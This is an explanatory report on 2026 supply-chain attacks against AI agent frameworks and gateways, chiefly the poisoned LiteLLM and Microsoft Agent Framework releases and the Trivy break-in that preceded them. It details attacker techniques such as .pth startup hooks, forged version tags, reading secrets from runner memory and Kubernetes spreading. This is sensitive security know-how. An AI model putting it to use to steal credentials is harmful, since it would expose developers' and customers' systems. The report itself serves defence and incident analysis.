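# Supply-chain attacks on AI agent frameworks and the secrets around their build systems

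## Agent frameworks, package registries and build systems

In a software supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that other people build on, and the code runs on their machines when they install or use it. In 2026 attackers used this method on packages for building AI agents. They published two malicious releases of LiteLLM in March (Pluto Security, *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*) and two of Microsoft Agent Framework on 17 November (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*). All four releases contained code that collected keys, tokens and other credentials. The machines that install these packages often have access to AI models, cloud accounts and business software, so one successful release can give attackers access to many systems.

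An agent framework is a software library for building programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools, for example to search a database or send an email. The model only produces text, so the framework runs the tools. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, reads the model's choice from the reply, runs that tool and returns the result for the next step. Many frameworks reach their tools through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model in a standard form called the Model Context Protocol.

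Microsoft describes its Agent Framework as the successor to its earlier frameworks, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. It supports models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. It also adds workflows, which connect several agents and ordinary functions in a graph that the developer predefines. Other frameworks in current use include LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit.

A model gateway passes requests to many model providers through one interface and holds a key for each. It does a narrower job than an agent framework because it leaves the choice of actions to the program that calls it. LiteLLM, a popular gateway, covers more than 100 model interfaces, according to Pluto Security, and a developer can change provider by editing a configuration setting. It can run inside a single program or as a server (a "proxy") that many programs share. Agent frameworks can also use a gateway. Pluto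 Security lists Google's Agent Development Kit among LiteLLM's adopters, alongside Stripe and Netflix.

### From source code to the user's machine

Users install frameworks and gateways as packages. A package is an archive of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Python programmers mostly download packages from a public registry called PyPI, using an installer called pip. JavaScript programmers use a registry called npm.

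A typical release begins in a source repository, often on GitHub, where a maintainer marks a finished state of the code with a version tag. The tag or a GitHub release can start the publishing job automatically, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, an unofficial guide. The job is part of the build system, or CI/CD, the automated service that tests, packages and releases software. A machine called a runner executes the job by fetching the source code, assembling the package and uploading it to the registry.

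The registry distributes the release to several kinds of machine. A developer installs it on a laptop to write code with it. A company's build runner installs it to test or assemble the company's own product. The release also goes into container images, which are sealed bundles of software from which deployed services start. The build runner matters most for what follows, because it may upload a package of its own minutes after installing other people's. Malicious code in an installed package can therefore find the credentials that the same job uses later to publish its release.

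Before a package registry accepts an upload, it requires proof that the uploader may publish under that package's name. The older form of proof is a publishing token, a long string of characters that the maintainer generates once and stores in the build system. Anyone who holds the token can use it from any machine. PyPI warns that a thief can keep using the token until its owner notices and revokes it.

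Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with an identity token. This is a short-lived statement, signed by the build system's operator, of which job is asking. (Developers also call it an OIDC token, after the OpenID Connect standard.) PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* gives the example of a token whose claims name a repository, a workflow file called release.yml and an environment called "release". The maintainers tell PyPI beforehand which claims to trust. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) sets out the exchange:

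1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token and sends it to PyPI.
2. PyPI verifies the signature and compares the claims with those that each project has registered.
3. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that covers only the matching projects.
4. The job uploads the release with that token, which expires 15 minutes after PyPI creates it.

PyPI also checks the permanent ID of the account that owns the repository. Otherwise, a stranger could register a username the owner had given up and gain the right to publish.

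With this arrangement, the build system no longer stores anything that a thief could use months later, but code running in a build can still request access if the job has permission. On GitHub, a job can request an identity token only if its configuration grants the "id-token: write" permission, which covers the whole job, including any package code that runs in it. Cloud providers also exchange identity tokens for access in much the same way, so malicious code that can request a token may gain access to cloud accounts as well as a package registry.

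Neither kind of credential verifies the contents of an upload, and PyPI does not require a package to match the project's public source code. Pluto Security thinks the LiteLLM attackers probably used a stolen publishing token to upload their releases directly to PyPI, without changing the GitHub repository. In that case, anyone who read the source code there would have found nothing wrong.

### Dependencies and version ranges

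A direct dependency is a package that a project lists by name. An indirect dependency is one that another dependency needs, and the installer fetches it automatically. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that agent frameworks depend on dozens of Python packages. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch found the LiteLLM malware through an indirect dependency. According to Snyk, he was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor, and the plugin pulled in LiteLLM. He noticed the malware because it made his machine run out of memory, which the attackers had not intended.

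Most projects accept a range of versions for each dependency. If a project requires "agent-framework, 1.26 or later", pip looks for the newest release that meets this and every other requirement. Before 17 November, a fresh install under that requirement produced 1.26.0, the last clean version. On the 17th, it could produce the attacker's 1.26.1 until PyPI blocked that release. Users didn't have to edit a file or approve an update to receive it. A stricter range that accepted only small fixes to 1.26 would also have allowed 1.26.1, because the attacker had numbered it as a small fix.

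Version ranges let a project receive security fixes without extra work, and can make it possible for two packages that both need a third to share a version. The alternative is pinning, which sets a dependency to one exact version, ideally together with a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents). The version then stays the same until someone changes it.

Exposure also depends on how often a machine installs its packages from scratch. If a laptop already has a version that satisfies the range, pip normally leaves it alone. Many build runners and container builds start empty each time, so they resolve every range again, perhaps dozens of times a day. PyPI took about three hours to quarantine LiteLLM, and Pluto Security considers even that window significant for a package with so many downloads.

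### When package code runs

A malicious package does nothing until its code runs. That can happen at three points: when an installer installs the package, when a program imports it, and when the Python interpreter starts.

Installers run code because some packages need preparation, such as compiling a part written in another language. In JavaScript, a file called package.json can name commands to run before, during or after installation; in Python, a file called setup.py can also run code at installation. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) notes that such hooks run before a developer has had a chance to inspect the package. Attackers once favoured them. In the sample of malicious packages behind *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), 56% started their work at installation, 43% while a program was running and 1% when someone ran the package's tests. That split is six years old and depends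 on the language. RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, had no install logic of this kind, and every malicious package found there started its work while a program was running. Python also has a prebuilt package format, the wheel, which pip only unpacks, so an attacker who ships a wheel needs a later trigger.

A Python program normally uses a package by importing it, which loads and runs the package's code. In May 2026 StepSecurity, a company that monitors build systems, installed a compromised Python package called durabletask on a test runner and recorded the runner's network connections. During installation, the runner contacted only PyPI's servers. The malicious activity began at import, so monitoring only the installation would have missed it.

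The remaining trigger, the .pth file, is less familiar even to many Python programmers. Whenever the interpreter starts, it looks for files ending in .pth in site-packages, the directory where pip puts packages. Most lines in such a file name a folder to add to the places where Python looks for code. Developers rely on this for editable installs, in which Python loads a package from the folder where its author is still working on it. But according to Python's *site* documentation, the interpreter also executes any line beginning with the word "import", a behaviour kept for backward compatibility. It does so at every start, whether or not the program uses the package.

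Legitimate packages use these startup hooks too. According to Debian's copy of the Python 3.14 documentation, their main purpose is to make modules importable, for instance by loading code that changes how Python finds them. Coverage.py, which records the parts of a program that its tests reach, uses a .pth file to start measuring in any further Python processes the program launches, before their own code begins. Its developer remarked in the *PEP 829* discussion that an environment variable would also work, and would spare him from shipping "a suspicious .pth file".

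His wariness is understandable. Any number of further statements can follow an import on the same line, and the code runs in notebooks, background services and build jobs that have nothing to do with the package. One of the two malicious LiteLLM releases and both malicious Microsoft releases started their code this way.

*PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) cited recent supply-chain attacks in proposing to phase out import lines in .pth files. Python 3.15, released on 9 October 2026, introduces a replacement, the .start file, which names a function for the interpreter to call. Import lines still work in 3.15 unless the .pth file has a .start file of the same name beside it, but Python will ignore them from version 3.18. The change makes startup code easier to inspect, but packages can still run it. Python's Steering Council approved the proposal and asked for its text to acknowledge that a malicious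 installed package poses the same threat as before.

Whenever package code runs, it has all the permissions of the user or job that started it. Operating systems grant permissions to a running program as a whole, and Python does not isolate the packages within a program from each other. A small library for formatting dates can read the same files and environment variables, and open the same network connections, as the application that uses it. On a laptop, this access includes whatever the developer can open, and on a runner it includes the secrets that the job received. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that "installing a package is an act of trust". He is right in the technical sense, because the installer has no setting that would let a package run but keep it away from the user's keys.

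### Hijacks, lookalikes and flaws

*Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) defines the attacker's goal as injecting malicious code into open-source artifacts so that it runs on the machines of people who use them. The LiteLLM and Microsoft cases were hijacks, in which an attacker gains the ability to publish a genuine package and issues a malicious release under its real name.

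An attacker can publish a lookalike package without such access, by registering a new name and waiting for someone to confuse it with a familiar one. *AgentGuard* (2026), which presents a tool for detecting these packages, gives pairs such as colour-string and color-string, or python-nmap and nmap-python. In a related attack called dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a public package under the name of one that a company uses only internally, hoping that the company's installer will fetch the wrong copy. Checking names carefully helps against lookalikes, but it would not have helped in November because both malicious releases came from the genuine publisher account associated with Microsoft, as IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* stresses.

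A hijacked package runs as normal program code and can copy a key from a file without involving a model. It relies on neither an ordinary software flaw nor prompt injection. An ordinary flaw is a developer's unintentional mistake, and to exploit it an attacker has to find a system that runs the flawed code and feed it input that triggers the mistake. Packages that work with language models have many such flaws, and *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) maps the public security advisories about them. The same literature covers prompt injection, in which text from an attacker gets a model to follow instructions its operator never gave.

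When attackers hijack a package, they put malicious code in its newest version, so the users who update fastest receive it first. This makes quick updating, the usual way to fix a flaw, a risk.

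## Which secrets an agent framework's environment holds

A secret is any key, password or token that grants access to whoever holds it. A program built on an agent framework needs many secrets because each tool may require its own login. For example, the program has to log in to a mail service to send an email and to an order database to look up an order.

Most of these secrets are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. Okta, which sells software for managing such credentials, says that where nobody manages agents centrally, the tokens are commonly stored in configuration files, long-lived and usable from any machine.

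### What the setup guides tell users to store

Programs usually receive secrets as environment variables, which are named values that a program gets when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Developers often keep them in a .env file, a plain text file in the project folder with one name and value per line.

In Google's *Go Quickstart for ADK*, the guide to its Agent Development Kit for the Go language, the user creates a file for the agent's code and a .env file for "API keys or project IDs". CrewAI, another agent framework, automates this step. Its project generator asks for a model provider and the API keys, and CrewAI lists a .env file among the files the generator creates. In CrewAI's quickstart, the .env file also holds a key for Serper, a web-search service, so CrewAI users have secrets for both a model and a tool from their first project.

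The sample program in Microsoft's first tutorial for Agent Framework uses the developer's existing login from the Azure CLI, a command-line tool for Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says the developer needs a role that permits use of an OpenAI model on Azure, or can supply an API key instead. Using the login keeps a model key out of the project folder, but the login also covers whatever else the developer is allowed to do in Azure.

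Microsoft's *OpenAI Agents* tells Python users to set the environment variable OPENAI_API_KEY for models from OpenAI's own service. The C# samples on the same page have a placeholder for the key in the source code. Agent Framework does not load .env files automatically, so Microsoft tells developers to add a line of code that loads them or to set the variables in their shell. The lack of automatic loading makes little difference to an attacker, because any program the developer runs can open a .env file. The malicious November releases searched two common project folders for .env files, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz.

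LiteLLM's gateway can issue its own keys to the people and programs that use it, which requires more secrets. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* lists two: a PostgreSQL database address that includes a user name and password, and a master key that an administrator uses to create the other keys. The quickstart's sample configuration adds a "salt key" for encrypting stored provider keys and puts all three in one block of environment variables. The values are placeholders that users should replace before any real use.

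All of these arrangements let the program read its secrets without human input, because a service has to be able to restart when no one is there to type a password.

### The secrets by kind

A model provider key identifies the account that pays for each request. The agent sends it with every call to the model, so the key is in the program's memory as well as in the file or variable it came from. Anyone who copies the key can run models at the owner's expense and, with some providers, read past conversations, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out.

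Cloud credentials can reach much further. An agent may need them to call a model in the company's cloud account, read files from storage or search an index. On a laptop, the command-line tools of Amazon, Google and Microsoft save these credentials in local folders. A deployed service can work without a stored credential if the cloud provider attaches a managed identity to it. Code on that machine then requests a short-lived access token from a local address, and a malicious package can make the same request. According to Read, the poisoned Microsoft releases requested tokens for 12 cloud resources this way. A token's permissions depend on the roles the company has given the identity. A thief gains little more than free model use if the identity can only call one model, but can also read the secrets in the company's key vault if the identity has access to it.

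Tokens for business software let the agent read a support mailbox, post in the company chat, update tickets or propose changes to source code. They are usually stored in environment variables or configuration files, and many grant more access than the agent's task requires. For example, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that personal access tokens for Coze, a platform for assembling agents, often carry permissions for most of an account. Okta writes that developers repeatedly connect agents to production applications with static tokens, partly because nobody can tell whether an agent is useful until it works with real data. A code-hosting token is especially useful for further supply-chain attacks because it can let a thief change a repository or its release workflow.

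Agents use databases to look up facts about customers and to store conversations. The database password usually sits in a connection string, a single line that also contains the server's address, the database name and the user name. Anyone who copies this line can log in if the server accepts connections from outside. The database account can often read and change production data.

Developers who connect an agent to MCP servers list the servers in a configuration file, and many put the tools' secrets there too. An attacker can then search one file instead of the settings of several programs. According to GitGuardian, popular setup guides encourage developers to put secrets in the file by showing API keys there, either among the server's environment variables or in the command that starts it. The company found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and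 confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. A separate GitGuardian article lists Google API keys as the most common type at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%.

An agent framework's environment may hold a publishing token because people who build agents also release packages, though the agent doesn't need the token. A developer who publishes to npm by hand may have one in .npmrc, the file where npm keeps its settings, and a release job may receive one as an environment variable. The token permits new releases of either one package or every package in the account, depending on how its owner set it up.

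Moving a secret from the agent's process to another gives limited protection if both run under the same user account. On Linux, a program can normally read the environment variables of other programs run by the same user. The November malware searched up to 300 processes for values that resembled secrets, according to Read.

### Why a model gateway concentrates keys

A company with ten agents and five model providers might have 50 copies of provider keys. With a gateway, only the gateway needs the five provider keys, and each agent gets a virtual key that works only at the gateway. The LiteLLM gateway lets administrators give a virtual key a budget, an expiry date and a list of permitted models. A malicious package in one agent would therefore find a key of limited use.

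A malicious release of the gateway would have access to all five provider keys at once. Trend Micro sums up this arrangement as "one package, all keys". An attacker who obtained the master key could also create new virtual keys. An administrator's virtual key allows this too, unless it has been restricted.

LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, so a thief who copies only the database cannot read them. But code that runs inside the gateway can read both the database password and the key that decrypts the contents. LiteLLM derives that key from the salt key, which it has users store in an environment variable on the gateway, or from the master key if there is no salt key. As of December 2025, the gateway also stored logged requests and cached answers unencrypted, so an intruder could read what users had asked the models.

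A company can keep its keys in a secret manager, a separate service that releases them to authorised programs. The gateway then needs a credential for that service. Under LiteLLM's instructions for Google's key management service, the user sets an environment variable that points to a file of Google credentials. According to Trend Micro, if the malware in the March releases of LiteLLM found Amazon credentials in the environment, it used them to request the contents of Amazon's secret manager.

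Trend Micro considers LiteLLM less risky as a library inside a single program, because the program supplies a credential with each request and LiteLLM doesn't store credentials centrally. A malicious release could still read the program's own keys, but the keys of the company's other agents would not be there.

Hosted tool servers can concentrate secrets in the same way. GitGuardian discovered a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers for its customers. An attacker could have used the flaw to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and obtain the API keys of thousands of customers.

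### Laptop, build runner and deployed service

Developers accumulate secrets on their laptops as they move between projects, and copies remain in places they have forgotten. The best evidence comes from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in November 2025 in which malicious npm packages searched the machines that installed them. GitGuardian scanned the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build outputs and editor settings. About 30% of the machines held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than 100.

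Those figures mix laptops with build runners, which made up 59% of the machines. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* puts the share of developer machines lower, at 23% of infections. Developers' own machines were the minority in both counts, but the exact split is uncertain because Wiz inferred the type of machine from its environment variables, using what it calls a basic method.

A runner may exist for only a few minutes, but it receives secrets that someone could use to change what a company releases. A deployment job needs permission to replace the running service, and a release job needs permission to publish. The need for a model key is less clear, because developers can run many agent tests without one by replacing the model with recorded replies and checking how the rest of the program handles them.

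An evaluation measures the model's choices, such as how often it picks the right tool for 200 sample requests. Recorded replies cannot be used to test whether a new prompt or model version makes those choices worse, so the evaluation job has to call a live model and needs a key to do so. Model keys can also reach a runner during deployment, when a job copies them from the build system into the new service's settings. If the team defines the key for the whole workflow, even a job that only checks code formatting receives it.

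The deployed service usually holds fewer secrets than a laptop, but they give access to real customers' data. The hosting platform normally supplies these secrets and stores a copy. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for Spaces, its application-hosting service, and advised affected users to replace them. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes the case and cautions that the disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

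Some teams build secrets into the container image, so every machine that starts the service gets a copy. GitGuardian examined container registries that their owners had left open to the internet and found secrets in 18% of the images. About 15% of those secrets worked. Owners who leave a registry open are probably careless in other ways too, so the share of images with secrets may well be lower across all companies.

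### A customer-support agent in all three places

Suppose that a shop has an agent to answer customers' emails. It uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic, runs in the shop's Azure account and works with three business tools: a support mailbox, a ticket system and the staff chat. The team has followed common setup guides and taken no special precautions. A malicious release of its agent framework could find the following:

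| Secret | Developer's laptop | Build runner | Deployed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model provider keys | In a .env file | In environment variables, for evaluations and deployment | In environment variables |
| Azure access | The developer's own login, saved by the Azure CLI | A stored password for deployment | A managed identity |
| Mailbox, ticket and chat tokens | In the MCP configuration file | In environment variables, if the tests use the real tools | In environment variables |
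| Code-hosting token | A personal token for all the developer's repositories | A temporary token for this job | None |
| Permission to upload the service's container image | Part of the Azure login | A stored registry password | None |

The laptop holds seven secrets, the runner up to eight, and the service five plus its managed identity, but the consequences of theft differ. A thief who copies the service's tokens can read customers' emails and reply to them. A thief with the runner's secrets can upload and deploy an altered image, and so control the service without breaking into it. The laptop's secrets also give access to the developer's other projects, including any unrelated to the agent.

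The build could run without most of its eight secrets. The tests can mock the three business tools, and the service can use its managed identity to fetch its production model keys from a key vault. The deployment job can exchange an identity token for Azure access, which replaces both stored passwords. The runner would then hold two model keys with low spending limits for the evaluations, the temporary code-hosting token, and permission to request an identity token. Only a deployment job that does not run the framework's code should have that permission.

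### How many AI keys leak in public

GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in new public GitHub commits in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. They made up between 4% and 5% of the 28.65 million leaked secrets of all kinds. The company scans commits for strings in the formats of particular services, and uses machine learning to recognise passwords and other secrets without a fixed format. Where a format often produces false alarms, the company counts a secret only if it worked when it first appeared.

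Hugging Face keys appeared more than 130,000 times, and GitGuardian also found 113,000 new keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. Keys for the services around the models, such as web search, retrieval and orchestration, grew five times as fast as keys for the main model providers, which is consistent with developers connecting models to more tools. Keys for OpenRouter, a hosted gateway that gives access to many providers' models with a single key, grew fastest.

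The totals are more reliable than the growth rates. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says these now identify some secrets it would previously have classed as generic, so part of the 81% may come from better labelling. Growth figures for single services also differ between the company's own publications. Leaked keys for the framework LangChain rose by 108% in the report and by about 200% in GitGuardian's later article. Providers are also hard to compare because GitHub blocks many commits that contain keys in formats it recognises, so keys from new providers are more likely to get through.

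Even the overall total depends on the method. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million leaked secrets for 2024, but its 2025 figure, reported as a 34% increase, implies a 2024 total of about 21.4 million. The totals differ because the company reprocessed its older data with a stricter filter for false alarms. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* calls the original 2024 figure "a vendor measurement, not a census", and notes that finding a secret does not establish that it worked or that anyone misused it. GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in high numbers.

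The same paper cites earlier research from outside the company that also found many secrets in public GitHub repositories remained valid long after they were committed. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. One reason secrets stay valid is that replacing a key can break every program that has a copy of the old one.

These counts cover keys that somebody published by mistake, so they don't measure what build runners hold. A build system normally keeps its secrets in a separate store and passes them to a job when it starts, so a team that never commits a key can still give its runner a dozen. The Shai-Hulud 2 data comes closer to measuring what runners hold, because the malware ran on the machines themselves, but it mixes runners with laptops and covers only machines that installed an infected npm package. GitGuardian's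 breakdown of the working secrets lists 1,071 GitHub tokens and 101 GitLab tokens but gives no figure for model keys.

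## How a stolen build credential led to the poisoned LiteLLM releases

The attack on LiteLLM began about a month before the poisoned releases, in the build system of Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Many software teams run Trivy automatically whenever their code changes. Attackers took over Trivy's releases and used them to steal secrets from the teams that ran it, probably including LiteLLM's publishing token.

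### The break-in at Trivy

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), in late February the attackers found a misconfiguration in Trivy's setup on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build system. They used it to extract an access token with broad permissions, which gave them a foothold in the automation that releases Trivy.

The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers used those to keep their access. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry on the vulnerability, describes how this may have happened. The team took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at the same time, so an attacker who still had a working token could have read the new secrets as the team created them.

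At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to alter 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action and all seven tags of setup-trivy. Both are "actions", reusable build steps that other projects call from their GitHub workflows. The attackers also used a service account to start Trivy's release automation, which published a malicious version 0.69.4 of the scanner itself.

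According to Aqua Security's timeline, the team contained the attack about three hours later, at 20:38. But its list of affected downloads shows that the malicious scanner remained available until 21:42, and the altered trivy-action tags until 05:40 the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attack began. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of the scanner as container images on Docker Hub, a public registry. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who pulled the affected images between the evening of 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

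The malware carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", and TeamPCP is a group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. Aqua Security notes that the label could be a false flag, but considers the attribution plausible because the code and infrastructure resemble the group's earlier work.

### Why nobody noticed the altered tags

A GitHub workflow usually names an action by its version tag. The tag is a label that points to a commit, which is a saved state of the code. Anyone with sufficient rights to the action's repository can point the tag at a different commit. A workflow that used an old version of trivy-action received the original code on 18 March and the attackers' code on the evening of the 19th, even though nobody had edited the workflow or approved an update.

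The attackers disguised the change by copying the author, date and message of each commit they replaced. The malicious script collected secrets first and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. Close inspection could have revealed the forgery, because the original commits carried GitHub's signature and the replacements had none. Some replacements were also dated 2021 but built on code from March 2026. A workflow doesn't check these signatures or dates before it runs an action.

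A workflow that instead pinned the action to an exact commit hash would have kept fetching the original code. Aqua Security recommends this and warns against relying on the "Immutable" badge on GitHub's release pages, which also appeared next to the poisoned tags. The company gives two explanations for why one tag, 0.35.0, escaped. In one place it credits GitHub's protection for immutable releases, and in another it says the attackers left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code they had built their forgeries from.

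### What a security scanner can see

A scanner looks for known flaws in a project's files, dependencies and container images. It has to read almost everything in the project, and may need a login to fetch private images. It doesn't need a publishing token or a model key, but like any other program in a build job, it can read the secrets the job receives.

On runners hosted by GitHub, the malicious action read the memory of the process that manages the job, where GitHub Actions keeps the job's secrets. This let it collect secrets that its own step had not received, even those a team had given only to a later step in the same job.

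In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs says the group chose its targets deliberately. Before LiteLLM, it had attacked Trivy and Checkmarx's KICS, which scans infrastructure settings. According to Raj, such tools, like model gateways, run where valuable credentials are likely to be. This explanation fits the sequence of attacks, though scanners are also attractive because so many projects run them.

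### How the attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM's build ran on CircleCI, a build service separate from GitHub Actions. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and chief technology officer, Ishaan Jaff, give the company's account of what went wrong. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. One step installed Trivy without pinning its version. In their account, a compromised copy of Trivy ran during a security scan and read the publishing credentials from the environment variables.

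The altered tags probably had no part in the theft from LiteLLM, though they help explain how the attackers reached Trivy's other users. The tags could only affect projects that used the Trivy actions, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found no reference to trivy-action in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. Other accounts do connect LiteLLM to the tags. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, for example, starts the chain of events with them.

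Boost Security's findings also make LiteLLM's explanation less certain. The scanning job installed Trivy from Aqua Security's package repository for Linux. Boost Security sampled the job's runs from 19 to 24 March, and each had installed the clean version 0.69.3. A run outside the sample could still have installed the malicious 0.69.4, or a developer or another job could have downloaded it from Trivy's release page or pulled it as a container image. Boost Security considers the release page and the container image the most likely routes if Trivy was the source.

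The statements that blame Trivy are not all independent. A LiteLLM maintainer blamed Trivy on the forum Hacker News on the day of the attack, but linked to a page of community research that drew partly on Boost Security's work. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the malicious releases to a token exposed through Trivy, but PyPI's staff worked with the maintainers on the recovery and may have learned the cause from them. Trivy is still the best explanation, since the same group attacked both projects within five days and LiteLLM's build installed Trivy without pinning its version. The exact machine and route of the theft remain unconfirmed.

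There is less doubt about what a thief could have found in the scanning job. CircleCI hides the values of secrets in its logs but shows their names, and Boost Security counted more than 230. They included PyPI credentials, GitHub tokens, production database addresses and keys for dozens of model providers. The job was meant to find security flaws, but it had everything needed to publish LiteLLM. Boost Security's count slightly overstates the number of secrets, because it includes ordinary settings such as time limits and server names.

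The attackers had at least one credential besides the publishing token. On the day of the attack they changed 182 repositories in Dholakia's personal GitHub account, and they needed a token for that account to do it. They could have taken that token from his laptop, but it could also have come from the build, because two of the names in the scanning job's log belonged to GitHub tokens.

### Two malicious releases, 13 minutes apart

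The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Neither version had a matching GitHub release. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the official build and uploaded both packages directly. The company later confirmed that no malicious code had reached its main source code.

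According to FutureSearch's analysis, the malware first collected SSH keys (which log a user in to other machines), .env files, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the machine's command history. It also copied the environment variables and requested credentials from the cloud provider's local service. It then encrypted the results so that only the attackers could read them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A company that had recorded its network traffic could tell from the recording that data had left, but not which secrets it contained.

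The malware next tried to spread if it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software runs containers. Programs in a cluster often receive a token for sending requests to Kubernetes. The malware used this token to request all the secrets in the cluster, then tried to start a container with full privileges on every machine. Both steps work only if the token has the necessary permissions.

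From each new container, the malware installed a backdoor on the underlying machine, and it tried to install the same backdoor on the machine where it had started. The backdoor ran as a background service and regularly checked for more programs to download and run. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove it, so a team that replaced its keys without finding the backdoor could have the new keys stolen too.

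The two versions differed mainly in when this code ran. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid it in the module for LiteLLM's proxy server, and it ran when a program imported that module. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), version 1.82.8 contained the same altered module plus a startup hook that ran the code whenever Python started. PyPI's report says less precisely that the malware "ran on install". If someone installed 1.82.7 but never started the proxy, for example because they used LiteLLM only as a library, the malware may not have run on their machine.

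### The fault that exposed the attack

The startup hook had a bug. It launched a second Python process to do the collecting, but the hook also ran in that process, which launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. This made Callum McMahon's machine unresponsive. FutureSearch says one of its engineers traced the cause with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Without the bug that crashed machines, discovery would probably have taken longer, perhaps by hours or days. Machines would not have crashed in this way if the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, which had no startup hook. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* goes further, arguing that without the bug nobody would have noticed and the theft would still be going on. But other people were already looking. On the morning of the attack, the researcher Adnan Khan saw messages in the group's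 Telegram channel that announced another large supply-chain attack and hinted at a GitHub project with more than 35,000 stars. Rami McCarthy, a researcher at Wiz, worked out that the project was LiteLLM.

A user reported the malware on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48, and the attackers tried to suppress the report. They closed it from Dholakia's account at 12:49. Boost Security later found 334 comments under the report, of which 293 were generic messages, such as thanks for a helpful tip, posted from 123 accounts. Most of these accounts were years old and seemed to belong to real developers, so Boost Security suspects that the attackers were using stolen GitHub logins. At least 72% of the accounts had also posted spam under the report on Trivy, which is strong evidence that the same people were behind both attacks.

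Between 12:58 and 13:01, the attackers made public 70 private repositories belonging to BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM. Several contained production system settings for named customers, including Adobe. Pinning LiteLLM did not protect those customers from this exposure, because the information came from BerriAI's own repositories.

### How long the malicious releases were available

LiteLLM says the two releases were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's report gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked downloads of the package. Other accounts round this up to three hours.

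PyPI's figure is the one to use because PyPI controls the quarantine and its timings agree with the independent record. PyPI received its first report of the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the public warning on GitHub appeared 69 minutes after the first release. A 40-minute window would have ended at about 11:19 UTC, before both the report and the warning. PyPI doesn't specify which of the two uploads it counts from, so the quarantine began at about 13:11 or 13:24 UTC.

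Figures of more than five hours probably come from LiteLLM's advice that anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 should check their systems. PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00 and had already blocked downloads for most of the three hours before that. The longer window is still reasonable because an installer can reuse a saved copy, and a company's internal mirror may continue to supply a release after PyPI has blocked it.

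### How many downloads, and of what kind

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two releases. Daniel Hnyk of FutureSearch counted 46,996 using PyPI's public download data. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that his count covers 46 minutes, so it leaves out more than half of the period before quarantine.

Either total could overstate or understate the number of affected machines. A single build runner can account for many downloads a day, and some downloads come from mirrors and researchers that never run the code. But an internal mirror may download a release once and pass it to hundreds of machines.

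PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack were unpinned. It compared the malicious downloads, about 780 a minute, with LiteLLM's average of around 1,700 a minute. Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens* relays a higher figure, 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 2,400 a minute, which would reduce the unpinned share to about a third. Both calculations assume that people install LiteLLM at the same rate all week, although the attack was on a Tuesday.

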